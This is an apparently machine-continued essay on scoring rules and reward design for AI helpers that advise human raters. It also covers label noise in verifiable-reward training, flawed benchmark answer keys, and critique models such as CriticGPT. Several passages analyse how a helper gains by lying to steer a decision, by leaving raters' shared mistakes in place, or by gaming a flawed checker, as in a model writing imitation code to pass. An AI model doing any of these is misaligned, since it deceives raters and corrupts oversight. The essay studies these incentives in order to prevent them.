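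Suppose the decision maker takes the option with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the helper's squared error is divided by the probability of the option taken. An honest helper expects a loss of 0.25 for A plus 0.09 for B, or 0.34. If the helper calls A hopeless, the expected loss for A rises to 0.50 and the total to 0.59, so honesty again gives the lower loss. Random choice without the division would favor dishonesty, with an expected loss of 0.234 for the honest helper and 0.131 for the dishonest one.

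The price is noise, which the possible losses of the honest helper show:

| Option taken | Result | Probability | Squared error | Loss after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success or failure | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| B | Failure | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| B | Success | 0.01 | 0.81 | 8.10 |

The variance of this loss is 0.61. It was zero when the decision maker always took A, and it would be about 0.06 if the developer could observe both options every time and add the two errors. Most of the 0.61 comes from the surprise in the last row, which occurs once in a hundred trials.

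Because of the noise, a trained model needs more data. Telling the honest message from the lie by a margin of two standard errors takes about 340 trials of each. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it takes about 3,600. In both cases the decision maker takes the lower-rated option about 35 times per message, so making random choices rarer spreads the lower-rated choices over more trials without reducing their number. Capping extreme losses can restore the incentive to steer the decision. With a cap of 2, the honest helper expects a loss of 0.28 and the dishonest one 0.19. Chen and colleagues describe the same conflict in terms of money, with the decision maker's worst-case payment growing without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

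In this example, the human decision maker's chance of success falls only from 50% to 46%. But the theorem requires some chance of taking every option, including a disastrous one. In their 2011 paper, Chen and colleagues concede that it is "simply not credible" for a manager to risk hiring the slower developer. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. If a rater occasionally accepts a doubtful change on a hunch, there is no known probability to divide by, so a computer would have to make the random draw.

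The decision maker loses much less when someone can observe an option without adopting it. A rater could always take A while the developer runs B in a test environment one time in ten and multiplies the error for B by ten. The honest and dishonest totals are again 0.34 and 0.59, and the decision maker keeps the 50% chance of success. Chen and colleagues give the similar example of a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the less likely ones are worth more. This kind of audit suits a program with a clear specification, but it cannot show how a job candidate whom nobody hired would have performed.

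Some research has looked at how to put these markets into practice. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version in which forecasters trade securities. It keeps the same expected payoffs, but the spread of actual payoffs may differ. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated learning agents that were scored by these rules and held separate pieces of information about a repeated choice among several options.

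### Asking for a recommendation

Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper also describes a way to avoid choosing at random. The decision maker asks a single expert to recommend an option and forecast only that option's outcome, then always follows the recommendation. The simplest payment is a percentage of the profit. If a helper receives a tenth of the value of a success, it expects 0.05 from recommending A and 0.01 from recommending B.

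More generally, the team proved that, apart from a technical condition, a suitable payment rule exists if and only if a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the decision maker's preferences. An honest expert's expected payment is again a convex function of those probabilities, and the expert recommends the option where it is highest, so the rule works if this function ranks options as the decision maker does. Someone who maximizes expected value always has such preferences.

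The decision maker learns nothing reliable about the rejected options, and the theory covers only one adviser. Another problem arises when the decision maker is a rater whose job is to judge the helper's work, because the scheme assumes that the rater follows the helper's recommendation, which leaves nothing to judge. If the rater can refuse, a helper with a fixed percentage still gets the most reward if A is chosen, but it does best by calling A certain to succeed, because its reward does not depend on the probability it states.

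### Advisers with a stake in the decision

So far, the helper has cared about the decision only because it affects the helper's score. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers advisers who also want a particular decision, such as a division head whose influence grows if the company funds a product. In his model, the decision doesn't affect the event that the adviser forecasts, so the decision maker always learns whether the forecast was right.

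To fit the example to this model, suppose the developer tests A whatever the rater decides. The rater already knows that B works 10% of the time and chooses A only if the helper's forecast for A is above 0.1. Suppose also that earlier training rewarded the helper for getting its own code accepted, that B is its code, and that it values having B chosen at 0.3. An honest forecast gives the helper an expected score of −0.25. A forecast of 0.1 for A lowers that score to −0.41 but gets B chosen, which adds 0.3 for a total of −0.11, so the helper lies.

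Boutilier proved that a payment makes honesty optimal if and only if it equals a proper score minus the adviser's own benefit from the resulting decision. The adviser responds to the payment plus the benefit, so their sum must be a proper score. Here the developer would deduct 0.3 whenever the rater takes B, which leaves −0.25 for honesty and −0.41 for the lie.

This remedy requires the developer to know the stake, though Boutilier shows that partial knowledge still limits both the adviser's gain from lying and the decision maker's loss. If the developer deducts only 0.2, lying earns −0.31 and honesty remains better, as it does for any underestimate smaller than 0.16. If A's true chance were 0.2, the helper would lose only 0.01 in accuracy by lying, so a much smaller underestimate would make lying worthwhile again, but the lie would then lower the decision maker's chance of success by only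 10 percentage points instead of 40. With a trained model, the stake is whatever preference training happened to produce, and developers would have to estimate it from the model's behaviour.

The same deduction cannot fix the original example, because the temptation of 0.16 there comes from the scoring itself, and its size depends on the two probabilities the decision maker is asking about.

### A share in the outcome

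In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay an expert who advises a decision maker trying to maximize expected utility. The expert recommends an option and predicts its outcome, and the decision maker takes that option. The payment can depend only on the prediction and the actual outcome. A payment rule is *proper* if the expert does best by recommending the option that is best for the decision maker and predicting its outcome honestly. The paper characterizes all proper payment rules.

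They first show that, apart from the recommendation itself, such a payment can strictly reward accuracy only about the recommended option's expected utility. Suppose the best option leads to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a bad option always leads to a single outcome. A payment for predicting the exact outcome would favour recommending the bad option, because its outcome is certain.

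Let *m* be the expected utility that the expert reports and *y* the utility that the decision maker then obtains. If the decision maker has no private information, their theorem states that a payment *s* is proper if and only if

*s*(*m*, *y*) = *F*(*m*) + *f*(*m*)(*y* − *m*),

where *F* is convex, *f* is its slope (or a subgradient, where *F* has a corner), and *f* is never negative. The theorem leaves aside some degenerate cases. In the general version, the expert also forecasts the decision maker's private evidence, and the payment has a separate term for each thing that evidence might turn out to be.

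For each report *m*, the payment is a straight line in *y*. An expert whose true expectation is *μ* wants the line that is highest at *μ*. Because *F* is convex, that is the line touching *F* at *μ*, which the expert gets by reporting *m* = *μ*. The expected payment is then *F*(*μ*). Since *F* never slopes downward, a better option never has a lower expected payment, and if *f* is always positive, the expert strictly prefers the best option.

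Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret *f*(*m*) as a number of shares in the decision maker's project, each paying *y*, and the rest of the formula as their price. Squared error is flawed because it makes a helper whose forecast is below one half better off if the project fails. When *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, −(*q* − *y*)² equals (2*q* − 1)*y* − *q*², so a helper with a forecast of *q* holds 2*q* − 1 shares, which is negative when *q* is below one half.

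| Payment for the option taken | Shares at forecast *q* | Expected payment if A is taken | Expected payment if B is taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error score | 2*q* − 1 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Squared-error score plus 1 for success | 2*q* | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| One tenth of the outcome | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The second row is equivalent to selling the helper shares at a price that rises as it buys. If the helper recommends A, it buys until the price reaches 0.5, which is what it thinks a share is worth. It then holds one share, bought for a total of 0.25, and its expected profit is 0.25. If it recommends B, it stops buying when the price reaches 0.1, and its expected profit is 0.01. The helper therefore recommends A, and the price at which it stops buying reveals its estimate.

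With several experts, the characterization still applies when each expert might hold information that overturns what the others report. In that case, no expert may bet against the project. The decision maker also can't pay experts in proportion to how much they change its beliefs, as an uplift reward tries to do, because a strictly proper payment gives a positive expected reward even to an expert whose information turns out to be useless.

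None of this accounts for the effort of investigating. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) study a decision maker who knows neither what experts could learn nor what it would cost them. Suppose that without advice the decision maker cannot tell A from B and succeeds 30% of the time. Identifying A is then worth 0.2. A single expert who receives half of any gain will investigate if its cost is below 0.1, although investigating would be worthwhile at any cost below 0.2. Compared with the ideal, the decision maker loses at most 0.1, either by giving away half the gain or by missing an investigation. They prove that no other payment has a smaller worst-case loss. With *n* experts, giving each 1/(*n* + 1) of the gain minimizes the worst-case loss.

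A developer training a model does not take the reward out of the proceeds, so the share can be as large as the developer likes. Its size matters only relative to any penalty for long answers or heavy computation. Such contracts also involve negative payments, which rule them out for people who cannot be made to pay, but a developer can give a model negative rewards in training.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give a reason to prefer a fixed share to a rising price. Suppose the helper could find out whether A's chance of success is really 0.8 or 0.2. A is better than B in both cases, so the decision would not change. But under the second row of the table, finding out would raise the helper's expected payment from 0.25 to 0.34, so the helper might do that instead of learning something useful. Only fixed shares avoid this problem, though they reward only the choice of option and not any further forecast.

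A share is also much less noisy than divided scores. About nine trials of each recommendation separate A from B by two standard errors, compared with 340 under random choice. But someone has to measure success. Hudson objects that people often cannot specify what they value, and that some outcomes may change their values or their ability to report them. If the developer measures success by the rater's satisfaction instead, the share becomes an approval reward.

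### Scoring helpers against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with the intensive-care example, uses at least two forecasters, so it needs neither random choice nor a measure of utility. The decision maker uses the most favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option that looks best. Each forecaster's final score is its own proper score for the chosen option minus the average proper score of the others, so the final scores always add up to zero. The outcome alone decides the scores, whereas in debate a judge picks a winner.

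If two helpers are honest about A and B, the decision maker takes A and both score zero. If one calls A hopeless and the other forecasts 0.5, the decision maker still takes A, and the liar expects −0.25 while the honest helper expects +0.25. If both call A hopeless, the decision maker takes B and both score zero, but either could gain 0.25 by switching to the truth. Overstating B also fails, because a helper who forecast 0.9 would get B chosen but lose to an honest rival by 0.64.

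A helper gains nothing by steering the decision toward a predictable option, because doing so raises both helpers' scores equally and the increases cancel. For any given option, the rival's score is fixed, so each helper does best by forecasting accurately. Either of two helpers can also guarantee a net score of zero by copying the other, so both expect zero in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report. If a false forecast altered the decision, the other helper could score above zero by correcting it, so no equilibrium includes such a forecast.

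Hudson proves that if all the helpers know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best option in every equilibrium and every helper forecasts that option accurately. Among scores that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Forecasts for the other options may still be wrong. The decision maker can correct them by sometimes choosing at random, and can limit the random choice to acceptable options, whereas Chen and colleagues' method requires some risk of taking a disastrous one.

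Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes. Training deliberately rewarded models for the effect of their forecasts on a simulated decision maker. Under ordinary scoring, models became very accurate about the chosen options, but their accuracy over all options fell and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Both kinds of accuracy rose under zero-sum scoring, and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also removed steering that models had already learned, fastest when the two competing forecasts differed.

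The proof depends on the helpers having the same information. Suppose one helper knows the true chances, while the other honestly estimates 0.3 for A and 0.45 for B. If the informed helper tells the truth, the decision maker takes A, and the informed helper scores 0.04 for its more accurate forecast of A. If it calls A hopeless, the most favourable forecasts are 0.3 for A and 0.45 for B, so the decision maker takes B and the informed helper scores 0.12. The informed helper again gains by steering the decision, this time toward the option its rival misjudged most. Hudson is less worried about this when both forecasts come from one model, and found no dishonesty in simulations where they differed somewhat, but leaves the theory for unequal information to future work.

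Human raters would also have to combine the forecasts as the proofs assume. Hudson acknowledges that someone who receives conflicting forecasts may not want to ignore the less favourable one, and shows that averaging them also works with two helpers if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. The proofs do not cover a rater who believes whichever helper writes more convincingly.

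## Where the known answers come from and what they cost

A verdict-accuracy reward needs a *label* that records the correct verdict on each answer. Labels come from five main sources, none of which is cheap, quick and reliable for every kind of task.

| Source | Cost | Delay | Usual label error | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Low | None | The edit did no harm, or the answer had other faults | Anything with a sound answer to edit |
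| Checkable answers | Low once someone has written the problem and the check | Seconds | The check rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones | Mathematics with a final answer, programs with tests |
| Texts that only the helper may read | Moderate, since someone must read the text in full | None once the questions exist | An ambiguous question or a missed passage | Questions about documents |
| Expert labels | High | Days to weeks | Experts share a misconception | Medicine, law, fact-checking, research |
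| Events that resolve later | Low | Weeks to years | A vaguely worded question | Forecasts |

A developer who plants an error knows what is wrong and where, but not whether the rest of the answer is sound. A model's own wrong answers look more natural, but their labels can also be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a set of supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems and removed the 16.4% that turned out to be correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had not recognised an equivalent form of the answer.

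Automatic checks make different mistakes depending on what they check. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that programs that compare a final answer with a key almost never pass a wrong one. But on average they reject 7–14% of right answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science. Tests of code more often make the opposite mistake and pass faulty code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from one coding benchmark, an automated search found a faulty program change that passed every test.

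A developer can create the gap between helper and rater by hiding a text, such as a QuALITY passage, from the rater. This is convenient, but the rater then lacks access to the text rather than skill. One accurate quotation may settle the question for such a rater, while someone who cannot follow a proof gains little from seeing its crucial line.

Expert labels provide known answers for tasks where raters lack skill. Bridgers's team used expert fact-checkers as the standard, and she said they chose fact-checking partly because its ground truth is arguably more objective than judgments of preference or quality. For questions that no single expert can answer, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking specialists only to rule out an option in their own field. If the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones, a rater's accuracy can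 be calculated from how often the rater picks it. With four options, a rater who picks it 10% of the time is right 70% of the time. Such labels carry less information than labels that give the correct answer. Distinguishing that rater from one who is right 75% of the time takes about 4,700 verdicts from each, compared with about 1,250 when the correct answer is known.

An advantage of using future events is that nobody knows the answer when the helper writes. But if a question takes two years to resolve, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the reward is available. Questions about past events avoid the wait, provided the helper has not already read how they turned out.

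### Labels that are wrong at random

Suppose each label is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of the question or the rater's opinion, and the rater is right with probability *p*. A yes-or-no verdict matches the label when both are right, which has probability (1 − *e*)*p*, or when both are wrong, which has probability *e*(1 − *p*). Together these give

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

Errors therefore shrink every difference in accuracy by the factor 1 − 2*e*. The table shows the effect on a comparison between raters who are right 70% and 75% of the time, for instance with two different helpers. The last column gives the number of verdicts needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

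| Labels wrong | Measured match | Verdicts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% and 75% | 1,250 |
| 10% | 66% and 70% | 2,130 |
| 20% | 62% and 65% | 4,000 |
| 30% | 58% and 60% | 9,500 |

Whether better labels are worth buying depends on what else a verdict costs. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studies the choice between many cheap labels and fewer good ones at various prices. When labels are used to reward a helper, each verdict also costs the rater's time. If that time costs $10 per verdict, each verdict needs its own label, and a label that is wrong a fifth of the time costs $1, then a perfect label is worth up to about $25. If ten raters judge the same answer, their verdicts share one label, and hiring more raters does not average out an error in it.

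Random errors also slow training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's own answers and gives 1 or 0. It shows mathematically that progress depends on how much more often the checker accepts right answers than wrong ones. This difference is again 1 − 2*e* when errors are equally common in both directions. While it is positive, the paper's theory predicts that training reaches the same final accuracy, but later. When it is negative, training makes the model worse, and in the paper's experiments on Python tasks this reversal occurred at the predicted point. However, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although 1 − 2*e* was still 0.4.

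Labels that err mostly in one direction also bias the raters' verdicts. Suppose a set of tests fails 30% of right programs and never passes a wrong one. A program that is right with probability *q* then passes with probability 0.7*q*, so the helper earns more reward on average from an acceptance than from a rejection only when *q* is above 1/1.4, or about 71%. The reward makes raters stricter than the developer intended, and the developer can't detect this from the scores.

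### Labels that share the rater's mistakes

Label errors do the most damage when they fall on answers that the rater also misjudges. Suppose 20 of 100 answers have wrong labels, and a rater working alone judges 70 of the 100 correctly. One helper corrects all 30 of the rater's mistakes, and another corrects only 10. In the last column below, the 20 mistakes that the second helper leaves are on the 20 answers with wrong labels.

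| | Verdicts truly correct | Matches if labels err at random | Matches if labels share the rater's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 70 | 62 | 90 |
| Helper that corrects all 30 mistakes | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Helper that corrects 10 and leaves 20 | 80 | 68 | 100 |

Random errors in the known answers don't change how the reward ranks helpers. But when the known answers contain the same mistakes that raters make, a helper that corrects every mistake scores worse than no help at all, and the highest reward goes to a helper that leaves the shared mistakes in place. If some raters start to doubt one of those mistakes, the helper gets a higher reward for persuading them to believe it again.

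Such overlap is likely whenever the people who write the labels resemble the raters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that annotators' mistakes can be correlated and that annotators increasingly pass their work to chatbots. When they do, the labels may share the helper's mistakes too. A panel of models offers limited protection. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

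A developer who knows *e* can estimate the true accuracy by solving the formula for *p*, but the estimate can be too high if the labels and the rater tend to be wrong on the same cases. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which treats the similar problem of checking an automatic judge against fallible people, shows that its correction requires the judge's errors and the people's errors to be independent once the truth is fixed. In the example, the rater's 90 matches would convert to an accuracy of 117%, which is impossible, so the developer would at least know that something was wrong. If only half of the wrong labels fell on the rater's mistakes, the match rate would be 70% and the corrected accuracy 83%, which is believable but still 13 points too high.

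Training experiments confirm that the pattern of a checker's errors can matter more than their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic using checkers with built-in flaws. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer close to the true one, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome.

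Zhu and Kang tested something closer to the shared-mistake case, using a model's own wrong answers as the answer key. A model trained with every label wrong was 9% less accurate on a standard mathematics test than one trained on correct labels. They attribute this to a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model earns reward for mistakes it was already inclined to make. With half the labels wrong, several published remedies did no better than ordinary training. One of these, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), corrects for known error rates and assumes that errors are random.

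*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) is more reassuring. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer left results close to normal. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5% with 10% of the labels wrong. All these experiments rewarded models for their own answers. I expect a helper trained on verdicts to tolerate fewer wrong labels, because it faces the rater's misconceptions as well as its own, but none of these papers tested this.

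### Errors in respected answer keys

Evidence published in 2026 made it clearer how often careful labels are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model must repair real open-source software and is graded by tests. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three expert engineers had independently reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a re-examination of 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the problem did not state. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

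The audit did not cover all 500 problems, but the flawed ones it found make up about 16% of that total. They were concentrated among the problems that a strong model failed to solve, which matters for training helpers. Help can add the most on hard questions, but a question may also look hard because its label is wrong. A developer who selects the questions that raters usually miss will therefore also collect bad labels.

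OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, says an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate campaign with five engineers per task judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected correct work and others passed incomplete work. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15–24% of tasks as unsolvable, so even the error rate found in an answer key depends on who checks it.

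The same problem occurs in FrontierMath, where labels are most expensive. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a researcher hours and sometimes days to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that on 12 June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

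Ordinary annotation can be worse. Zhu and Kang rechecked 600 items from BIRD, a widely used set of questions paired with database queries, and had to correct 372. Models trained on the uncorrected items were 5–12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

AI assistance made some of these audits practical, but it could also introduce the model's mistakes into the labels. As a precaution, OpenAI had its engineers form their own view of each task before reading the automated analysis. This matters more if a similar model will later be the helper. Publishing an answer key creates another problem, because models may memorize it. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's reference repairs or problem details. A helper that remembers the key can lead raters to the right verdict without examining the answer or learning anything it can use on a new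 one.

### The case for using the labels directly

One objection to this expense is that a developer who has labels doesn't need a rater. The developer can use the labels to reward the answering model for being right, or to train an automatic judge to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) take this for granted in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study of models trained on an AI judge's verdicts. They write that if labels existed, "one would simply use them directly". In their mathematics experiments, training on labels reached a peak accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 74.7% for debate and 72.6% for training on the judge's approval alone.

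Rewarding an assistant through a rater's verdicts also loses much of the information in each label. A judge trained directly on the labels gets 1 for a right conclusion and 0 for a wrong one, but an assistant's reward also depends on how the rater responds to its message. If an accurate message raises raters from 50% to 70% correct, it takes about 46 verdicts with the message and 46 without to separate the two rates by two standard errors. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained a critic on labelled solutions. The critic learned to classify the solutions accurately when trained to do so directly, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing a fixed AI judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy.

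A shortage of labels does not by itself justify using assisted raters. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used an automatic judge to train a model to write research plans, and repeatedly updated the judge with new expert comments. They matched the result of direct expert scoring with a tenth as many expert samples, although the "expert" was a stronger model standing in for a person. A developer with a few hundred good labels could try this method before hiring any raters.

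The best reply is that people may need help on tasks other than the ones that have labels. A developer could use labels on mathematics and code to train a helper for people who assess research proposals or long reports, which have no answer key. This is worthwhile only if assisted people do better on the new tasks than an automatic judge trained on the same labels. Suppose people score 70% on the new tasks alone and 76% with the helper. If the judge's accuracy falls from 85% on familiar tasks to 65% on the new ones, the helper is worth having, but if it falls only to 80%, the developer should use the judge.

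Assisted raters could do better than the judge if they can check what the helper points to, even when they could not have found it themselves. For this to happen, the helper must have learned to show evidence, which the reward alone does not ensure. Raters must also know something about the new task that the judge does not, or be able to look something up. The faults in the labelled tasks must resemble those in the new tasks closely enough for practice in finding them to carry over.

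Even then, a developer could train a judge directly on labels, ask it to explain its conclusions, and show the explanations to raters. The proposal has to outperform this alternative. The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that it might, since their model trained only to answer correctly wrote explanations that left readers unsure. A fair test would train both systems on the same labels and have raters use each on an unfamiliar kind of task, with the answers held back for scoring. The same test applies in medicine or law, where a person must make the final decision however good the automatic judge is.

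## Critiques that help people find bugs and other flaws

The most studied kind of help is the critique, a list of faults that the helper claims to see in an answer. OpenAI published two early experiments with trained critics, on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. Neither rewarded the critic for the verdict that a rater reached after reading its critique. The models are now several generations old, but the experiments show in detail how developers train critics and what they measure.

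### Summaries with hidden flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. For example, if a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, a useful critique would be that the kingdom is in a video game. The model learned by imitating examples that contractors wrote. Its training used no reward, so it didn't depend on whether a critique helped the reader.

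To test the critiques, the team gave contractors a passage of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, a question about it and a summary, and asked them to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. In half of the trials, contractors also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could copy any of them with a click. Some summaries came from the model, some from people writing honestly, and some from people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. The people who planted flaws described them and later checked whether the contractors had found them.

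| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws listed per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Listed flaws that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries in which contractors found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The gain on planted flaws is about 2.5 standard errors, and contractors took hardly any longer. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. The share of flaws that were valid barely changed, but contractors listed more flaws in total, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

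Most of the additional flaws were minor. In one randomly chosen sample, the model wrote five critiques of a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, and all five were about the spelling of "principals". A contractor marked three as helpful. The word is misspelled, but correcting it does not help anyone decide whether the summary represents Pompeo accurately.

The experiment therefore shows that people found more flaws, which is only part of uplift. Every misleading summary was flawed, so rejecting one was always correct, and the other summaries had no independent ground truth. Saunders and colleagues point out that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a sound critique of a bad one.

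They had first tried a test closer to verdict accuracy, in which contractors chose the better of two summaries and the combined judgment of five unassisted people served as ground truth. Critiques written by people made a single contractor significantly more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and within the noise. The team dropped this test because it took too much labelling to detect an effect. The test would also have counted against a contractor who believed a critique exposing a flaw that all five people had missed.

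### Detecting a flaw without describing it

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether their model could detect flaws that it failed to describe. They had it write two summaries of the same text and compared two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, people judged how valid and severe each critique was, and the summary with the milder critique was chosen. If the estimates select better summaries than the critiques do, the model can detect something that its critiques leave out.

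The estimates selected better summaries than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The same was true of logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The comparison is imperfect because each method has an advantage the other lacks. Selection by critique benefits from someone checking each critique against the truth, while the estimates can reflect clues that aren't flaws, such as the writing style of a contractor whose answers are often poor.

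McAleese and colleagues later studied code and found many cases where a critic caught a bug that a classifier missed. They had trained the classifiers to recognize code in which someone had planted a bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still named the bug about 54% of the time. A model's ability to classify answers is therefore a poor guide to which flaws its critiques can point out.

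A helper that detects a flaw but cannot describe it can still earn a reward for verdict accuracy by telling a trusting rater that the answer is wrong.

### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. Contractors first planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. One function was supposed to return *n* separate empty lists. The edited version returned the same list *n* times, so adding an item to one list added it to all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

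To keep the bugs difficult, contractors ran an existing AI critic on the edited code and were asked to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The team also updated the critic twice, so contractors tested later bugs against a stronger version.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

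- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a complaint too trivial to matter?
- Did it contain a fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the others?

The reward model learned to predict the overall ranking, so CriticGPT's reward was a predicted rating of the critique itself. Nobody used a critique during training to decide whether to accept the code, and the contractors who rated the critiques already knew where the bug was.

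Knowing about the planted bug made contractors' ratings more reliable. A contractor who knows about it can easily tell whether a critique mentions the bug, instead of having to investigate every claim. Contractors agreed much more about which critique was better when the code had a planted bug and they had a description of it. Critics trained only on unedited code did far worse in automated tests. But an informed contractor can also give a high rating to a critique that someone who didn't know about the bug would misunderstand or reject.

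### Thorough critiques and invented problems

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include nitpicks and invented problems. McAleese and colleagues used a search to control this balance after training. CriticGPT's critiques quote a piece of code and then comment on it. The search forces the model to begin a quotation, generates four possible continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another quotation and repeats the process, for four rounds in all. Of the 28 critiques produced along the way, it selects the one with the highest value of

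reward model score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The standard setting produced critiques with about four quoted passages on average. Without the search, CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but could be less thorough on naturally occurring bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

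McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would most improve the judgments of people using the critiques. They considered training a separate coding model on the judgments collected at each setting, but that was too expensive. Measuring verdict accuracy would be cheaper. A developer could give raters critiques produced with different bonuses, for a mix of sound and faulty programs, and keep the setting that led to the most correct verdicts.

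### People, the model and both together

The evaluation used two sets of bugs. Contractors planted the first set. The second consisted of natural bugs, which were mistakes ChatGPT had made and a contractor had caught during ordinary rating. The natural bugs were easier to find and less severe than the planted ones, and because a contractor had caught each of them, they left out the mistakes that people overlook.

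ChatGPT and CriticGPT both named planted bugs far more often than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries and to the difficulty of some bugs. They estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search.

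On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons. They preferred critiques from teams of a person and CriticGPT to critiques from a person alone in 60% of comparisons. The person in each team started from CriticGPT's text and could edit it, often deleting comments and less often adding them. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of people alone, but no more comprehensive than the model's. They contained fewer invented problems than the model's critiques but more than those of people alone. At a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams invented fewer problems than the model did at any setting.

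A further test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Where CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Most of these tasks were not about code, so the critic was useful beyond its training data. But the comparison overstates CriticGPT's effect on reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Some reviewers may also have agreed with a wrong critique.

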